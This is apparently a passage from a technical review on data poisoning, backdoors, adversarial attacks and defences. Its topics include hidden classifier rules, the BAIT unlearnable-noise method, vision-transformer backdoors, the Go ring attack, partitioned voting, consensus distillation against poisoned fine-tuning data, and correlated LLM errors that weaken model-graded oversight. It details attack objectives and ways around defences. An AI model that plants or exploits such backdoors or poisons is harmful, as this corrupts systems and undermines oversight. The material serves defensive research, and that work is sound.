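Honest people also adapt to classifiers. Loan applicants change what they can to look creditworthy, whether or not they can repay. If the lender hides its rule, they try to work it out. In Germany, volunteers donated data to help reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) ask in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* whether a lender gains by hiding its rule from such applicants.

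Let $f$ be the lender's rule and $\hat f$ the applicants' guess at it. Let $\mathrm{err}(f, \hat f)$ be the share of applicants whom the lender misjudges when they adapt to their guess. The price of opacity is

$$\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f, f)$$

the extra error that the lender makes because applicants have to guess.

For example, suppose applicants' scores follow a standard bell curve and those with a score of at least 0 can repay. Raising a score by 1 costs 1, and a loan is worth 2. If the lender publicly set the bar at 0, everyone above $-2$ would gain by reaching it. The lender therefore sets the bar at 2, which is worth reaching only for people who start at 0 or higher. If everyone knows the bar, the lender makes no mistakes. The table shows what happens if applicants have to guess it.

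| Guessed bar | What applicants do | Applicants misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (correct) | Everyone who can repay reaches 2 | 0% |
| 1.9 | Those between $-0.1$ and 1.9 stop at 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 don't move | 47.7% |
| 2.1 | Those between 0.1 and 2.1 reach 2.1, and those between 0 and 0.1 give up | 4.0% |

If half the applicants guess that the bar is 1.9 and half guess 2.1, the lender misjudges about 26% of them, even though only 0.6% of the original scores lie between 1.9 and the real bar of 2. The small mistake matters so much because applicants raise their scores only as far as they think necessary, so nearly half of them end up just below the real bar. In a simulation with the same bell curve and costs, the price of opacity stayed near 30 percentage points even when applicants had learned the rule quite accurately.

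Ghalme and colleagues also simulated applicants' responses using 20,222 real loan requests. Hiding the model lowered its accuracy by about 9 points when each applicant had seen few earlier decisions, and still by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. Accuracy was measured against the platform's own risk grades, not records of who repaid. Secrecy most harmed people with few contacts to learn from. One applicant would have been accepted if she had left her details unchanged, but nearly everyone she knew had been refused, so she changed them and was refused too.

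Secrecy can also help the lender. Let $E$ be the group of applicants whose result depends on whether the rule is public. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in $E$ gets the loan under the public rule and is refused under the secret one. Refusing them is a mistake if they can repay and a correction if they can't. The corrections can't exceed the public rule's total error, so

$$\text{price of opacity} \;\ge\; \Pr(E) - 2\,\mathrm{err}(f,f)$$

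Secrecy therefore always raises the error if $E$ is more than twice the public rule's error. Otherwise secrecy can lower the error, as it did in a simulation with two overlapping bell curves.

This theory applies less directly to attackers. In the example, secrecy never lets in anyone who can't repay, so a lender who worried only about cheats would have no reason to object to it. The theory matters more for systems such as spam filters and automated graders, where honest users adapt too. It also assumes that the lender designs its rule for people who know it. A lender who could predict applicants' guesses about a hidden rule could set a better threshold, but hiding the rule makes those guesses harder to predict.

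### What outside auditors lose

An owner who hides the weights and training data from attackers often hides them from outside auditors too, which makes planted behaviour harder to find. For example, Khaddaj and colleagues' search for triggers requires the training data and thousands of new training runs.

Access to the weights also gives an auditor an advantage that a poisoning attacker can't remove with a secret key, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) explains. If the key is part of the trigger, a defender who sees the input can read the key. Otherwise, the model has to learn the trigger's rule from poisoned examples, and a rule that ordinary training can learn isn't as hard to work out as a good cipher. The argument doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights.

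Auditors who can't access a model's weights can't always compensate by checking its training data. The Phantom Transfer attack survived even a defence in which another model paraphrased every training example. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

Publishing the weights would let anyone test the model, but it would also help attackers craft adversarial examples or reconstruct private training images. An owner can instead give the weights to selected auditors under a confidentiality agreement. Other researchers then have to trust the auditors' findings, because they can't repeat the tests.

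## Tests of whether models with different biases resist the same attack

An owner who can't hide a model's biases can combine several models with different biases, hoping that an attack on one won't work on the others. This helps only if the models fail on different inputs.

### Three models and one vote

Suppose that three models each decide whether a picture shows a car or a truck, and the majority's answer counts. An attacker's change to the picture fools each model 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two models fail together is

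$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

so voting cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Suppose the models share a weakness, and the attack fools all three on 5% of the pictures. On the rest, each model fails independently 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The vote is now wrong on about 5.8% of the pictures, twice as many as before. If the models always failed together, voting would not help. Shah and colleagues saw this with ten networks that all relied on the same noisy feature.

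Majority voting makes an attack succeed more often when it already fools each model most of the time and the failures are independent. If an attack fools each of three models 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 89.6% of the time. Many backdoors succeed more than 80% of the time, so an ensemble needs most of its members to be hardly affected by the attack.

The attacker can also choose his inputs. If 2.8% of pictures fool the vote, an attacker who can test 1,000 pictures in advance will find about 28 that work. An attacker who can compute the models' gradients can search directly for a change that fools two of them. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) describes each model as having some directions in which a small change fools it, so the attacker needs a direction that several models share.

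### Pretraining and unlearnable examples

The starting weights are part of a learner's inductive bias. Most tests of unlearnable examples start from random weights, but developers often start from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting from a pretrained network largely undoes the effect of most existing noise. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on altered ones.

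| Noise in the training images | Random starting weights | ImageNet starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Robust error-minimising | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Game-theoretic | 13.25 | 23.17 |
| BAIT (the new method) | 10.18 | 14.40 |

The pretrained network scored 84.10% when trained on clean images, and one kind of noise barely changed that score. The game-theoretic noise still worked on this network, but a pretrained ResNet-50 scored 71.42% despite it.

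The 84.10% is low for CIFAR-10. Other researchers' ResNet-18s reached 92% to 95% starting from random weights, so the training recipe may have affected the comparison. A second experiment gives better evidence that pretraining was the cause. When Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the network's resistance to the noise steadily declined.

A pretrained network already has features that help it tell a car from a truck. Under the compression account of simplicity bias, these features shorten the description of the legitimate rule, so the noise may no longer be the simpler cue.

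BAIT, short for "Binding Artificial perturbations to Incorrect Targets", gives all the images in a class the same noise pattern. If $x_i$ is an image of class $i$ and $\delta_j$ is the noise for a different class $j$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{error}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_j),\, j\big) \quad \text{where } \theta \text{ minimises } \ \text{error}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, i\big)$$

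The second part imitates the victim, who trains on trucks with truck noise and the label "truck". The first part requires the resulting model to classify a truck with car noise as a car, which happens only if the model relies on the noise and ignores the vehicle. Ordinary error-minimising noise only has to make the correct label easy to predict, and a pretrained network can often predict that label from the picture alone.

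In each round, the attacker trains a copy of the surrogate for one step, adjusts the noise to lower the copy's error on the wrong labels, and then trains the surrogate itself. In the first stage, each example's wrong label is the incorrect class that the surrogate rates most likely. In the second stage it is a random incorrect class, and in the third it is the one rated least likely. The first stage alone reduced the victim's accuracy to 23.68%, the first two to 20.60%, and all three to 14.40%.

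The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim's network was pretrained. Noise made with an ImageNet surrogate also worked on networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 (20.58%) and on photographs of house numbers (9.75%). The new objective mattered much more than the choice of surrogate. In a test on CIFAR-100, a surrogate with random starting weights did nearly as well as a pretrained one, while giving the older error-minimising method a pretrained surrogate lowered the victim's accuracy only from 61.82% to 59.84%.

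BAIT shares some weaknesses with earlier attacks. Accuracy recovered to 71.88% when a tenth of the images were clean, and to 68.08% with the heaviest JPEG compression. Li and colleagues didn't test BAIT against the linear projection that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used to remove another kind of class-wide noise.

The researchers also tested noise made with a ResNet-18 on three pretrained vision transformers, which resisted it better than the convolutional networks did. With one of the older kinds of noise, transformers kept more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The researchers credit richer pretraining, but the difference could also come from the transformers' architecture or from the use of a convolutional surrogate to make the noise. BAIT still did more damage to the transformers than the older methods did.

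### Backdoors in convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to connect, so it has weaker built-in assumptions about images.

This didn't protect transformers in the tests that Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) reported in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*. They poisoned less than 10% of the training images in each of three datasets and fine-tuned two transformers and three convolutional networks. BadNets patches succeeded at least 95% of the time on the transformers and at least 88% on the convolutional networks. WaNet's warping succeeded at least 98% of the time on all five models.

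Nearly every attack in these tests came close to its maximum success rate, so differences between architectures are hard to see. But the checkerboard trigger, with only 20 poisoned images, worked less well on the transformers, perhaps because they had also learned the ordinary task less well.

Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, tested a hidden-trigger attack with 600 poisoned images, or 0.05% of ImageNet. They trained only the final layer of each network. They also tried a defence that finds the part of a test image that most influences the answer and covers it with a black square. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

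| Network | Type | Without defence | With black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 55.0 | 49.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 34.8 | 37.2 |
| ViT-Base | Transformer | 61.4 | 16.4 |
| PatchConv | Transformer | 38.4 | 14.4 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 83.9 | 31.0 |

The transformers differ from one another more than the two types differ on average, so an owner can infer little about a network's vulnerability from its type. The type is a better guide to which defence will work. The method for locating influential regions found the trigger in transformers but usually missed it in convolutional networks. The black square also reduces accuracy on clean images, by about 2 points for ViT-Base and 11 for CaiT, and the defender has to know the trigger's approximate size.

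Doan and colleagues found a similar difference when they deleted random patches from the input. On two of the three datasets, deleting almost half of the image had little effect on a transformer's clean accuracy, but deleting even a small part sharply reduced the success of a patch trigger. When the trigger was spread over the whole image, shuffling the patches made clean accuracy collapse, but the trigger kept working. In both tests, the difference between the effects on clean accuracy and on the trigger was smaller in convolutional networks. A defender can therefore detect triggers in a transformer by checking how often its answer changes when patches are deleted or shuffled.

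An attacker can exploit the transformer's biases too. *PASTA* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trigger trained in one patch of a transformer's input also works in neighbouring patches, whereas in a convolutional network it depends on its position. The researchers used this to build a backdoor that the attacker can activate from any patch, with an average success rate of 99.13%. Their comparison of architectures is weak because it sets a large pretrained transformer on ImageNet against a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The small network also ended in two dense layers, which give each position its own weights and could alone explain the sensitivity to position.

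### A Go attack that survived a change of architecture

The board game Go is a stricter test because researchers had already blamed one known weakness on convolutional networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lures the program into forming a ring of stones that it wrongly treats as safe, then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

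KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network had learned to use local patterns to judge whether stones were safe, which fails for large groups. To test this, Tseng, McLean and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer and trained it entirely on games against itself (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). The original attacking program, unchanged, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games, compared with 97% against an earlier KataGo.

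The new architecture may not explain this drop, since the original attacker had similarly low success against other convolutional programs it hadn't trained on. Even a 2.5% win rate is surprising, because the attacker plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games, even though the transformer searched 65,536 positions before each move. The attacker could query the transformer's network but couldn't see its weights.

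The new attack used the same kind of ring, with small differences in how the stones around it were arranged. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution wasn't the cause and suspect that self-play was. A program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent who exploits its misjudgement of rings. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake.

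Changing the training data had a similarly limited effect. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attack, but a retrained attacker still won 56% of games against a later version. Switching to a transformer took 563 days of GPU training time, and the transformer played worse than a convolutional network given the same amount of search.

### Training models to rely on different features

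If different architectures tend to learn the same feature, an owner can try to force models apart during training. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many classifiers together and penalise pairs that respond to the same changes in the input. For classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the training loss is

$$\sum_i \text{error}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i\neq j} \nabla g_i \cdot \nabla g_j$$

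The gradient $\nabla g_i$ measures how each input value affects the classifier's top score. If two classifiers are sensitive to the same pixels of a digit, their gradients align and the penalty is large. $\lambda$ controls the penalty's weight.

They tested this on an extended version of the joined images, with four pictures in each: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Any one of the four is enough to predict the label. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best of 32 models when only one picture is informative. Guessing would give 50%.

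| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts only | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| With the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Only this picture informative in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Without the penalty, all 32 models used only the digit. With it, some models used the clothing, some the house number, and some the photograph, but more still relied on the digit or the clothing than on the house number or the photograph. A simple vote among the models could therefore still follow a planted digit. To benefit from the penalty, the owner has to pick the right model, either by testing the models on examples where the planted cue fails or by inspecting what each one uses.

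The gains on real photographs were small. In a task that involved recognising activities against unfamiliar backgrounds, the best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, and the whole ensemble from 63.1% to 66.1%. The method takes little compute because the classifiers are small and can share one large feature extractor. All the experiments ran on a laptop. But sharing the extractor gives an attacker a single component to target, and Teney and colleagues didn't test resistance to attacks.

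*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) adds a term to the training loss that encourages the members of an ensemble to make different predictions. It reports that adversarial examples transferred less well between the members on CIFAR-10. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later test with more attack iterations found the defence less robust than its designers had thought.

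### Voting over separate training data

An ensemble can also resist poisoning when its members have the same biases, if each is trained on different data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into $k$ parts, train one network on each part and take a vote. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example changes only one network.

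This gives a guarantee that holds for every possible poison. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, each added or removed example can at worst move one vote from the first to the second. Leaving aside ties, the answer can't change until the attacker has made more than

$$\frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

such changes. Suppose 33 of 50 networks answer "car" and 14 answer "truck". After nine changes the vote is at worst 24 to 23, so "car" still wins. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

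Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each network learns from so little of it. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the vote was right for 70.16% of clean test images, and for half of the test images it was both right and guaranteed against nine changes. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the corresponding guarantee fell to five changes. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from few examples, so 1,200 parts still gave 95.85% accuracy, with a corresponding guarantee against 448 changes.

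The checkerboard attack altered 20 CIFAR-10 images, which counts as 40 changes. With 50 networks, no guarantee can exceed 25 changes, so this defence guarantees nothing against that attack, although the vote might withstand it in practice. Unlearnable examples would defeat the defence more thoroughly, since their noise can be in every part of the training data. The guarantee also doesn't cover adversarial examples, which may fool all 50 networks in the same way.

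Accuracy falls much less if the owner trusts the images and worries only about false labels. Each network can then learn features from all the images but use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed half of the test images against 392 false labels.

Training 50 small networks took only about 75 minutes of GPU time in total, but the owner then has to run all 50 for every prediction. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method. The method is harder to apply to language models, because changing one word changes the probabilities of every word after it, and many different answers are acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) therefore also certifies the narrower claim that the poison can't make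 the model produce a particular harmful output.

### Learning what several sources agree on

Those guarantees assume that the attacker controls few examples. But when a company buys fine-tuning data from several suppliers, one supplier's entire data set may be poisoned. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) train a separate copy of the same base model on each supplier's data. These teacher models then jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and a fresh copy of the base model learns from those answers.

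The simplest rule for combining the teachers takes the lowest probability that any of them gives to each possible next word, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a poisoned teacher gives "panda" a probability of 40% and a clean one gives it 2%, the minimum is 2%, while the average would be 21%. A second rule changes the base model's probability for a word only when all the teachers move it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes.

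In one test, two teachers learned to end their answers with a joke, and lists of numbers gave each a preference for a different animal. The student ended 86.17% of its answers with a joke, while mentions of the two animals combined were only 0.55 percentage points more frequent than in the base model. The method worked without requiring anyone to find the hidden signal in the lists.

In another test, four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. With the second rule, the students classified 86.4% to 87.5% of requests correctly, compared with 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in at most 5% of 80 answers. The rule requires all the teachers to agree, so one clean teacher was enough to block the bad advice.

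Requiring unanimity also blocks useful behaviour that one supplier's data lacks. When only three of four teachers had learned the jokes, the minimum rule produced none in 128 answers. Requiring only three teachers to agree raised that to 104. But when Narang and colleagues applied this looser rule to medical advice, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one bad teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three.

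The main weakness is that agreement doesn't make a behaviour safe. An attacker who poses as several suppliers can create the agreement, and independent suppliers might make the same mistake. The researchers didn't test suppliers who adapt their data to the rule. Their medical teachers also differed mainly in whether they had seen the bad data, because teachers of the same kind trained on identical examples. The owner must fine-tune one model per supplier and run all of them to rewrite the training data, but afterwards needs to run only the student.

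### Shared errors among large language models

Few owners can train several large language models, but many can buy access to models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different such models are by counting how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

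More accurate models agreed more in their errors. On the first leaderboard, the fitted relationship predicts that two models from different companies will agree on 60% of their joint errors if both have average accuracy, and on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the second leaderboard, a shared base architecture added almost 8 points, so choosing different architectures reduces agreement somewhat. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

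Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, or the answer key is wrong, good models will agree without sharing a weakness. But Kim and colleagues also cite work from 2025 that found similarities inside the models. One study translated between different models' internal representations of text, and another found similar activity at similar depths across networks. Similar representations could help an attack spread, as Phantom Transfer did between model families.

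None of these measurements involved an attacker, so they don't show how likely an attack on one company's model is to work on another's. Attacks that depend on one model's weights, such as hidden signals in number lists, mostly fail on other models, even those that make similar mistakes on exam questions.

Shared errors cause a more immediate problem when one model grades another. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own company but also appeared across companies, so using a competitor's model as the grader removes only part of the overrating.
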